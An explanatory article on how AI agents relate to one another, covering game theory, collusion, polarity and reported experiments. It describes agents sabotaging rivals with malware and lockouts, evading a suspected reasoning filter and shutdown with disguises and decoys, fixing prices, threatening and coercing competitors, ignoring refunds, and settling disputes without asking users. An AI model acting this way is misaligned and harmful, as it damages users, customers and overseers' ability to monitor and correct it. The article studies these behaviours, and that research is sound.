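# How AI systems relate to one another: rivalry, alliance and subordination among AI agents

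## What AI agents are and the ways they can relate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or other software. A system that takes the request "find me a flat under £900 a month", searches the listings, writes to landlords and books viewings is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question and stops is barely one. No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 44 researchers, tends to use the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. An agent's principal is the person, organisation or other agent it acts for.

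As people deploy more AI agents, the agents interact more often in markets, in shared codebases and on shared servers. How those interactions turn out is a separate question from how well each agent serves its principal, because two agents can each do exactly what their principals asked and still leave both principals worse off.

Software is easy to copy, so once a developer has trained a model, it can run millions of copies, called instances. Instances of the same model aren't necessarily on the same side. Training fixes a model's general abilities and habits, but what a particular instance tries to do depends heavily on the text it receives, above all its instructions. If the buyer and the seller of a used car both use the same commercial model to haggle for them, the two instances can be working correctly and still have opposing aims, because one has been told to pay as little as possible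 and the other to get as much as possible.

Copies do stay alike in how they go about things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an account of experiments that the AI developer ran on its own Claude models, has a nice example: when 30 agents running on one model all started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them opened a branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) under the identical name "mvp-game-loop". So instances can share nearly every habit and still work against each other, as three did when Anthropic told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. (Training may also instil some restraint that all copies share whatever their instructions, so opposed instructions don't settle by themselves whether two instances will fight.)

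### Six relations

One relation is indifference, in which neither agent's work affects the other's. For example, Anthropic searches open-source software for security flaws by running separate agents in parallel on separate codebases, and the agents don't need any information about each other. Another relation is exchange, in which each agent gives something to get something. An AI travel agent, for instance, pays an airline's agent for a seat.

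Two agents are rivals when one's success sets the other back. Hammond and colleagues describe a very simple case from 2011, in which two sellers' pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. Rivalry isn't always harmful, and customers usually want sellers to compete.

In an alliance, agents work together but remain separate. Anthropic tried this with the same search for security flaws. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and a list of 15 software projects, and asked them to review one another's findings. This swarm, a large group of agents that share information and coordinate their work, found 266 flaws, while agents working alone found 21. The comparison favours the swarm, which processed about four times as much text and could search places the solitary agents hadn't been told to search. Within the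 code that both groups searched, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. But the swarm's members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which agents without contact can't do for one another.

Subordination means that one AI system gains lasting power to direct what another does. Researchers set up a mild version in another Anthropic experiment, in which swarms of agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game. In some runs, they used the prompt to name one agent the CEO and tell the others to take assignments from it. The games were bad with or without a CEO. It is more worrying when an agent acquires such a position without anyone having assigned it.

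Absorption goes further, ending a system's separate existence as its resources or goals pass into another. For example, a company with two customer-service agents might transfer one agent's records, permissions and open cases to the other, then switch the first off. The boundary between subordination and absorption is less clear for software than for firms or states, because whoever can rewrite an agent's instructions doesn't have to destroy it or bargain with it. The same model keeps running with the same skills but serves a different goal.

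### A prisoner's dilemma on a shared server

Whether agents become rivals or allies depends partly on what each stands to gain. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other parties' choices, can represent these gains. For example, two agents, A and B, might send jobs to a server with limited capacity. Each can wait its turn or flood the server with repeated requests. The table shows how many jobs each completes in an hour, using invented numbers.

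| | B waits | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 9 |
| **A floods** | A 9, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B waits, A completes 6 jobs by waiting and 9 by flooding. If B floods, A completes 1 by waiting and 2 by flooding. Flooding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both flood and complete 2 jobs each, though they would have completed 6 each if both had waited. This structure is the prisoner's dilemma, and its standard terms for waiting and flooding are "cooperating" and "defecting".

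Mutual flooding is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. That makes it stable, but it's still a bad outcome.

Something similar happens with real agents. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with finite capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. They were soon sending requests 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million job requests and had 117 accepted. There were more than two agents and no one had specified the payoffs, but the trap looks the same.

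A situation is zero-sum (strictly, constant-sum) when the parties' gains always add up to the same total, so that one can gain only what another loses. Chess is zero-sum, and so is a race between two agents for the last seat on a flight. The server example is not, because the combined total ranges from 4 jobs to 12. A and B both want to avoid the worst outcome, though their interests conflict over who gets ahead. Situations that mix shared and opposed interests in this way are called mixed-motive. Haggling over the used car is also mixed-motive, because although every pound on the price passes from one side to the other, both may lose if they fail to reach a deal. Hammond and colleagues think, plausibly, that the vast majority of strategic interactions in the real world are mixed-motive.

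Whether a situation is zero-sum, mixed-motive or common-interest affects how a designer prepares an agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium has a guaranteed minimum result however its opponent plays, so its designer can largely ignore who the opponent is. Mixed-motive and common-interest situations offer no such guarantee. They often have many incompatible equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, and an agent does well only if it settles on the same one as the others.

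The dilemma can be resolved in several ways. The server's owner can cut off agents that flood it, which makes flooding less worthwhile. If the agents meet every day, the threat of retaliation the next day can make waiting worthwhile. The agents can also agree to wait if each can make a commitment, which means binding its future conduct in a way the other can rely on.

An agent facing a near-duplicate of itself might also reason that the duplicate will probably choose as it does, so the only realistic outcomes are 6 jobs each or 2 jobs each, and it should therefore wait. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. The objection is that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A still completes more jobs by flooding, whatever B does. Decision theorists have never settled the question. The limited evidence from current agents suggests that similarity alone isn't enough to produce cooperation.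 In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk to one another, Anthropic found that they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which wrecked their scores.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by how far the agents' objectives overlap and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

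Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to coordinate. The survey includes a small demonstration with two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. The researchers trained one version on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling left. Both versions had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the special training. The researchers had built in the conflict, but each version's convention was workable on its own roads, so the failure came entirely from pairing them.

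Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any failure to cooperate in a mixed-motive situation, meaning any outcome that the parties could have replaced with one that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. Mutual flooding fits this definition. So does their example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, once other people's assistants do the same. In ordinary usage, a conflict is narrower and involves agents with incompatible goals acting against one another in ways that harm both. The broad definition also covers a depleted fishery, even if no one fishing there acted against anyone else.

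Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible for the agents didn't want, at somebody else's expense. The server table shows how similar it is to the cooperation that people do want. If "wait" becomes "keep the price high", "flood" becomes "undercut" and the numbers are profits, the structure stays the same, but the corner with 6 each is now a cartel, and customers would be better off if the agents undercut each other. Collusion can be explicit, through messages, or tacit, when each agent watches and matches the other's moves. After German petrol stations took up price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that led to collusion. They also use the word for agents that had no reason to compete. For example, an agent whose job is to check another's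 work colludes if it lets through something it should have reported. Several proposals for keeping AI systems safe depend on this not happening.

The survey notes in a footnote that miscoordination should tend to shrink as AI systems improve, because they will communicate better and have better models of other agents. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents can pursue more effectively. Making each agent faithful to its principal is not enough to prevent this. If the principals' interests diverge, faithful agents will act on those differences when they deal with one another.

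The scheme sorts failures by objectives and covers power less fully. It includes coercion and extortion as kinds of conflict, but has no separate category for one agent taking lasting control of another. An older literature discusses that kind of control, but in systems much more capable than any that exist.

### One dominant system or several

In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or actor can prevent every other from rivalling it, while in a multipolar outcome several of comparable power persist. The contrast owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his idea of a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic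 world republic or a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else, so a singleton can arise by agreement as well as by conquest. Writers on AI have focused on the route in which an agency with a decisive technological lead uses it to stop the others from catching up.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, explains this as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The book also discussed multipolar scenarios, and Bostrom (2017) used both "unipolar" and "multipolar" in a paper on open AI development. Later writers often apply the terms only to superintelligences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape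 the future.

The number of poles can differ from the number of instances. Grace points out that the copies of one model might together outperform all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they don't act as a unit. Conversely, a singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

Having several powerful AI systems also doesn't guarantee that they will restrain each other for humanity's benefit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer multipolar outcomes because at least some of the systems would probably be aligned with humanity's interests. Bostrom is warier because systems built from one template may all contain the same flaw, and a balance of power may not last. He also points out that rivalry among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that lived alongside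 them.

### How the subject came to attention

Computer scientists have worked on groups of interacting programs for decades. In 1980 Reid G. Smith introduced the contract net, in which one program announces a task, others bid on it, and the announcer picks a winner. Until recently, most research on systems of several agents dealt with either teams that shared a goal or pure opponents, as in Go and poker. It left out mixed-motive situations, where interests partly align and partly conflict, although most situations in life are of this kind.

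AI safety research mostly studied single systems. Hammond and colleagues offer two explanations. First, few groups of advanced agents were in use, and those few worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Second, nobody had solved the problem of making even one advanced system safe, so the harder problem of making several safe together could wait. That order was reasonable while agents seldom interacted.

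Exceptions included David Manheim's 2019 catalogue of failures specific to multi-agent systems and Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict among very advanced systems. In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposed making cooperation a field of AI research in its own right, covering both people and machines. Hammond and colleagues' survey, published five years later, added unwanted cooperation.

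The survey still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but it cited some that traded million-dollar assets and others that recommended actions to military commanders. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those among people, and those between people and agents, before anyone understood how to make them go well. Its experiments suggested that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending a request and getting back a result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic was testing its own models in settings it had designed, and it expects agents in the wild to behave less uniformly. But by then the question of how agents deal with each other was no longer confined to experiments. In July a large group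 of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

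## How incompatible instructions turn agents into opponents

A single agent often receives contradictory instructions, and it usually follows one of them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 openly available language models on 1,080 scenarios containing mutually exclusive instructions. The models followed the first instruction between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in the same message, and between 23% and 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. This isn't a principled way to choose, but the agent still picks an instruction and continues working.

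If two incompatible instructions go to different agents, neither agent has to choose between them. Each has one clear task and something that keeps getting in its way. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents in this situation ended up writing malware against each other, although no one had told them to fight.

### Three agents and one backend

The researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). A fourth virtual machine held the Python backend of an application, the part that runs on a server. Each instance had to migrate this backend to a different programming language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 of these episodes for each model and watched each one for four hours.

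A company could create the same conflict by accident if three managers each asked an AI agent to modernise the same system and the managers hadn't consulted each other. The agents can write three versions of the program side by side, so their tasks conflict only when a version has to go live, because a backend can't be both entirely in Rust and entirely in Go.

The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could change or remove the others' access to it. They had no ready-made way to message each other, so an agent could explain itself only by leaving a note in the codebase they were fighting over.

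### From interference to sabotage

The agents came into conflict just by doing their jobs. When the Rust agent deployed its version, it replaced the TypeScript agent's version, which the TypeScript agent then restored.

Anthropic reports that instances of every model then quickly assumed the others were impeding them on purpose. The word "paranoid", in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, doesn't quite fit, because another agent really was undoing each agent's work. The mistake was about motive, since the other agent was only following its instructions. But once an agent acted on the assumption by deliberately sabotaging another, the assumption became true, because an agent that has just lost its account is right to think that somebody is trying to stop it.

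The sabotage got worse as the episodes went on. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept finding and shutting down rival programs. They also planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work, and some of the malware could copy itself. They tried to protect their own contributions from similar attacks.

At least some of the agents seem to have understood how serious this was. Claude models write out reasoning before they act, and in one such passage an instance of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other two, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues." It then weighed this against an endless war of installations that would leave the live system unusable for everybody. Comparing the two made the attack look like a public service, which is a familiar way to justify a fight.

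Anthropic traces the problem to agents reading their instructions too literally. Someone who says "buy me new shoes" also cares about size and price, and a sensible shopper knows that without being told. Likewise, a manager who asks for a migration to Rust presumably doesn't want two colleagues' projects sabotaged to achieve it. The researchers found the worst escalation in the two oldest models they tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and attributed it to a recurring failure to consider the other agents' goals.

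### Force, passivity and truce

The researchers sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent settled it by locking out its rivals. It ended in passivity if all but one agent gave up and refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. Some episodes reached none of these endings within the four hours.

In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They left apologies in text files or in the notes that accompany changes to code, cleaned up their malicious programs, explained the clash and asked a human to step in. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had itself "behaved badly".

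Outcomes differed greatly between models. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the most capable model it had trained, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still open after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The researchers classified episodes by their final state, so the 98% includes some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The figure therefore measures how often the agents ended up at peace, even if they had fought earlier. In a real company, a 20-minute lockout can still take a service down, and an agent that has been thrown out and let back in is not negotiating from quite the same position as before.

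Anthropic takes these lockouts as evidence that a model's ability to make peace doesn't simply grow with its other abilities, and that a model better at executing plans may also resort to force sooner. That is a reasonable caution about how the episodes unfolded, but their outcomes matter too, and Mythos 5's were far better than those of the two oldest models.

### The tournament

For the people who gave the instructions, the outcomes differ less than their labels suggest. Only one language can be chosen, so at least two of the three people will be disappointed whatever the agents do. But the outcomes can differ in who makes the choice and whether anyone tells these people about it. A lockout leaves the choice to the most effective attacker, while a person makes it if the agents stand down and ask for help.

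In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead agreed to hold a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each of the three languages, and the winner kept the codebase.

In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent made the proposal after working out that Rust would probably win. It needed measures that looked neutral enough for the other two agents to accept but still favoured Rust. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and elsewhere reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing the measure to suit the result. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and dropped the tasks their users had given them.

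The truce stopped the sabotage. It rested on a test that all three agents could check, and the losers kept to the result, though agents with more at stake might not. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent critique of the experiments, argues that the delegation still failed, because the agents' agreement dropped two of the three users' requirements.

The objection is good but needs narrowing. Two users were bound to lose the migration they had asked for, but they could still have had a say in the decision. Suppose one of them wanted Go because the company's staff know Go and will have to maintain the system for ten years. A performance test doesn't measure that, and the Go agent gave up that argument without asking whether it mattered. The users hadn't agreed to a contest or chosen what it would measure.

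This comes close to collusion, yet the same cooperation ended the fight. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers want training to produce agents that stay focused on their assigned goal instead of adopting a group's, but that aren't so attached to that goal that they take extreme action for it. The losers in the tournament were accommodating but represented their side poorly. An agent that refused every compromise would be too attached to its goal.

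Asking a human avoids both faults, if one is available and answers in time. Anthropic acknowledges a tension between wanting agents that can work for hours unsupervised and wanting them to recognise when to stop and defer. An agent that can settle a dispute on its own can also do so without telling anyone.

### How much the design explains

The researchers wrote the conflict into the instructions, so the experiment can't show how often such conflicts arise. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* calls it closer to a stress test and warns against using the 98% to estimate what happens in ordinary use. With 120 episodes, chance alone would shift the figure by only a few percentage points, but every episode used the same situation, and nobody knows how typical that situation is.

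A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one case of what the company called "multiagent turf wars", found through automated monitoring of most of the company's internal use. Instances of Mythos 5 were supposed to solve maths problems separately, but a fault sometimes started them in the same directory, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with, and used disguises and decoys to try to avoid being shut down themselves.

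These agents apparently came into conflict just by getting in each other's way, since no one had given them contradictory instructions. Like the agents in the experiment, they misread the cause, but they came up with a different explanation. Some concluded that an automatic filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and stopping them when it found one, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. This may well be the real deployment behaviour that Anthropic says inspired the August experiment, though Anthropic doesn't identify the case.

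The accident should make us more doubtful about the 98%, because it involved the same model that made peace so reliably in the experiment. Perhaps the agents in the experiment had an easier puzzle to solve. A rival's half-finished Go code shows what the rival is trying to do, while a program that suddenly stops gives a maths agent very little information. The *System Card* describes no truce among the maths agents. It calls such episodes very rare, which is somewhat reassuring, but we would also expect them to be rare while few agents share a workspace.

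Permissions explain much of how the agents fought. An agent without administrator rights can't lock anyone out. Several security practitioners made this point to TechRadar. Seemant Sehgal, head of the security firm BreachLock, said conflict was foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them, and the researcher Jeremiah Fowler recommended giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. This advice is old and sound, though some of these commentators sell security products. Following it would prevent the most harmful actions but wouldn't end the conflict, because two agents that are both legitimately allowed to install new versions can keep replacing each other's work indefinitely.

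*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* suggests that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by picking one language before any work began. That would work inside one organisation, but not when the agents belong to different firms, because no one can read all the instructions and choose among them.

All the agents in an episode were also copies of one model, and it isn't clear how this affected the result. Copies may more easily guess one another's intentions and favor the same compromise. They may also escalate together, since they will probably think of the same countermeasures. Anthropic reports no episodes that mixed models of different ability or from different developers.

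*The Troy Moment* (2026) examines mixed groups in a different setting. It gives coding agents a real bug to fix and a protected test that no correct fix can pass, then observes how they respond, alone and in groups. Agents typically rechecked a peer's claims before acting on them, and mixed teams set norms for one another and escalated problems. This gives some hope that variety helps, but those agents shared a task and had no reason to see one another as obstacles.

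Rerunning the backend experiment with one change at a time would be more informative. The agents could be told about each other at the start, lose their administrator rights, or be given a message channel. Anthropic reports no such comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the conflicting instructions and how much from the agents not knowing about each other or having excessive permissions. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes, Anthropic released the results as a blog post without a formal paper or code, which makes it difficult for outsiders to replicate the experiment exactly.

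Mythos 5 may also have suspected that it was being tested. Anthropic found it somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. In other tests, the model's behaviour didn't change dramatically when researchers tried to reduce this awareness, but Anthropic reports no such check for the fight over the backend.

Even so, every model that Anthropic tested escalated to sabotage, with no attacker involved and no instruction to do harm. Anderson interprets this as overeagerness. Developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to make agents better at finishing tasks. He argues that as this training becomes more aggressive, increasingly subtle mistakes may cause conflict even where everyone meant the agents to cooperate. The maths agents in the faulty directory seem to be an example.

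### Damage without hostility

Agents can also obstruct each other without sabotage, as they did when they flooded Anthropic's job queue. In one run, the system accepted only about one request in 20,500.

An agent that asks more often is more likely to be asking when room opens up, so it writes a small background program to send requests. At 30 requests a second, one such program would need about 22 hours to send that run's 2.4 million requests, and ten would need a little over two. One agent doing this might hardly affect the system. But copies of one model behave alike, so when one writes such a program, nearly all of them do, whereas in a group of people a few would write one and the rest would check back later.

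The figure comes from a single run, but it still helps show how this conflict differs from the fight over the backend. No agent had to suspect another. Each request was ordinary by itself, and someone looking for malicious code wouldn't have found any.

Better understanding also helps less in the job queue than in the fight over the backend, which could end once the agents realised that their rivals were only following instructions. In the queue, as in any prisoner's dilemma, an agent still gains from flooding even if it knows the others are innocent. Adding other kinds of agents might reduce the total load, but the greedy ones would then get most of the places.

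Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says the forum's success would depend on how developers prompt the agents and how inclined the model is to collaborate. A limit that the system enforces, such as a quota for each agent, wouldn't depend on that inclination.

Sometimes a simple rule is enough to coordinate agents. An engineer at Anthropic described an early prototype in which many Claude agents worked on one codebase, and each claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that tracks changes to the code forced the second to pick another. The agents' changes still clashed frequently, but they were able to resolve the conflicts. They shared a goal, so none of them would have gained by ignoring another's claim. The three agents with the Python backend would have gained from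 ignoring a claim, and their administrator rights would have let them delete the file that recorded it.

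## How AI sellers undercut, collude with and make dependents of one another

A seller can harm a rival by charging less and taking its customers, without touching its files or accounts. If the two agree not to undercut each other, their customers pay more. Economists have a simple account of when such agreements can last. In simulations, AI agents have made and broken many of them.

### The arithmetic of a shared price

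Suppose three agents sell the same bottled drink on one street, and each pays $1.50 a bottle wholesale. Customers buy from whoever is cheapest and split evenly between sellers with equal prices. If all three charge $2.15, any one of them can drop to $2.14 and serve the whole street. The others then undercut that price, and this continues until the price is close to $1.50 and the sellers make almost no profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it can happen with as few as two sellers.

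This is another prisoner's dilemma, and as with the shared server, meeting every day can change the result. Suppose customers on the street buy 300 bottles a day. At $2.15, each agent sells 100 and makes a $65 profit. An agent that drops to $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192, but from the next day on the others sell at cost and nobody profits again. If every agent keeps to $2.15, each makes $195 in three days, which is already more than an agent could make by cheating.

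Which is better depends on how much the agent cares about the next day. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, a dollar the day after is worth δ², and so on. An impatient agent has a low δ, and so does one whose owner may switch it off tonight. If n sellers share a total profit of π in each round, keeping to the agreed price is worth

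(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/n) / (1 − δ)

while undercutting by a negligible amount is worth π, once. The agreement can therefore hold if

(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A cartel of three sellers needs a δ of at least 2/3, and a cartel of eight needs at least 7/8. The profit cancels out, so in this model the size of the margin doesn't affect a cartel's stability.

The result is easier to understand if δ is the chance of another round. A colluding seller gets one nth of the market each round, so it needs n rounds to earn what cheating would bring in one. To keep colluding, three sellers must expect at least three rounds, counting the current one, and eight must expect at least eight.

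This assumes that the other sellers notice a price cut at once. If they take k rounds to respond, the cheat gets the whole market for k rounds, and the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With three sellers and a two-round delay, δ has to be at least about 0.82 instead of 0.67. A public price list should help customers, but it also helps a cartel because it shortens the delay.

A known final round is worse for the cartel than a delay. No seller has a reason to hold the price in the last round, because the others can't punish it afterwards for undercutting them. Since the price will fall in the last round anyway, no seller has a reason to hold it in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

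Meeting the condition doesn't make sellers collude, either. Selling at cost in every round is still an equilibrium, and sellers who want to collude have to settle on a price, which the formula doesn't determine.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested whether pricing software could collude without being instructed to. They had simple programs repeatedly set prices against each other and learn by trial and error. The programs couldn't exchange messages, yet they ended up charging more than competitive sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually raised their prices back. The theory of collusion requires this kind of punishment for price cuts, and the programs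 learned it without being programmed to use it.

These programs needed an enormous number of rounds to learn, which made them a doubtful guide to real shops. Language models don't need that many, because their training already covers price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices. The agents quickly reached high prices, and harmless-looking changes to the prompt's wording affected how high those prices were.

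Anthropic ran a version with newer models and more sellers. It put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, gave them all the same wholesale price and had each maximise its own profit. Some groups also had a private channel. In the first round of one game, an agent wrote in the channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

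Anthropic then removed every means of direct communication. The agents could still see a public board listing everyone's prices, and they used it to match each other to the penny.

Anthropic counts this silent version as collusion too. Matching prices don't prove it, because fully competitive sellers with equal costs would also all charge the wholesale price. The stronger evidence would be how far above the wholesale price the agents settled, but Anthropic's account doesn't give that figure. It also doesn't report whether eight agents found it harder to hold a price than three did, or how long the agents expected to keep playing, so the game doesn't test the 1 − 1/n condition.

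It does suggest how agents get past the problem of choosing a price. Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity, which can make ordinary competition disappear. Human sellers who can't talk may each have a different idea of the right price, but copies of one model with the same costs and the same price board will probably think of the same number. Then there is very little left for them to agree on. (It also makes tacit collusion hard to detect, since nobody has sent an incriminating message.)

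### Vending-Bench Arena

These pricing games leave out most of what running a business involves. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has a simulation that includes more of it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which one agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Each agent starts with $500. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

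In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. In Andon's July 2026 round, the agents knew that their competitors were also AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes an Arena prompt that instructs each agent to outperform the others and "maximize your profits relative to theirs." After a year, all but the most profitable agents face shutdown.

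This wording changes the incentives. If only relative profit counts and every seller keeps to a high price, they all get richer but nobody moves up the ranking. Between two sellers the contest is then zero-sum, and a price agreement is useful only for getting the other seller to keep its price high while you undercut it. With three or more, two sellers can still gain by working together against another. The fixed end date also gives every agent a reason to defect before the others do. A calculating agent in the Arena should therefore be willing to propose a cartel but reluctant to stick to it.

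Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, suggested to the other agents that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. All the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle, and it promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

If Sol's promise was true, the price cut gained it little. A machine can't sell more bottles than it holds, so an agent that would have sold out anyway just sells out sooner, for a cent less per bottle. Undercutting pays when there aren't enough customers for everyone, or when the first machine to empty can restock before the others.

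Sol's opponents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The balances in the table come from TechFeed. The other figures come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and Andon's own post.

| | Final balance | Truces broken | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
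| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 | no figure |

Opus 5 looks the least trustworthy here because it broke 11 truces, but its rate of betrayal might be similar to the others' if it made many more deals. The refunds are easier to interpret. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money with no clear penalty. Yet Sol won, and its refunds averaged only about $110 a run over the six runs.

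(Some reports have Opus 5 winning. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credits it with the highest average balance, $11,182, but according to TechFeed that is its average from the solo test.)

### How the cartels worked

By then, Claude models had been fixing prices in the Arena for months. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

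Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that accepted a price-fixing proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". To enforce agreed prices, Opus 4.8 frequently threatened a price war against agents that went below them. In one message, it told a competitor that it and another seller had far deeper reserves, and that the competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom."

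That threat differs from the one in the textbook model, where a price war hurts every seller equally. A price war that bankrupts a poor seller does little harm to a rich one, so the rich seller's threat to start one is more credible. The cartel then starts to resemble a hierarchy in which the best-funded agent decides what counts as cheating.

Models also differ in whether they propose collusion or accept it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five runs in which Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices in any of the runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted one.

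Andon knew that five runs were a small sample. In further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That is suggestive, but if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination, but Andon found that the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

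Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that might pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, before moving on to proposals to set price floors or divide up products. Dividing up products is also collusion, because if one machine sells only water and the other only crisps, neither has to undercut the other, and there is no agreed price for either to cheat on.

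### How a supplier gains control of a rival

Members of a cartel stay independent, and any of them can quit by changing a price. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to get more control over a competitor than a cartel would give it.

Andon tested this version against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, this version turned one competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did anything like this.

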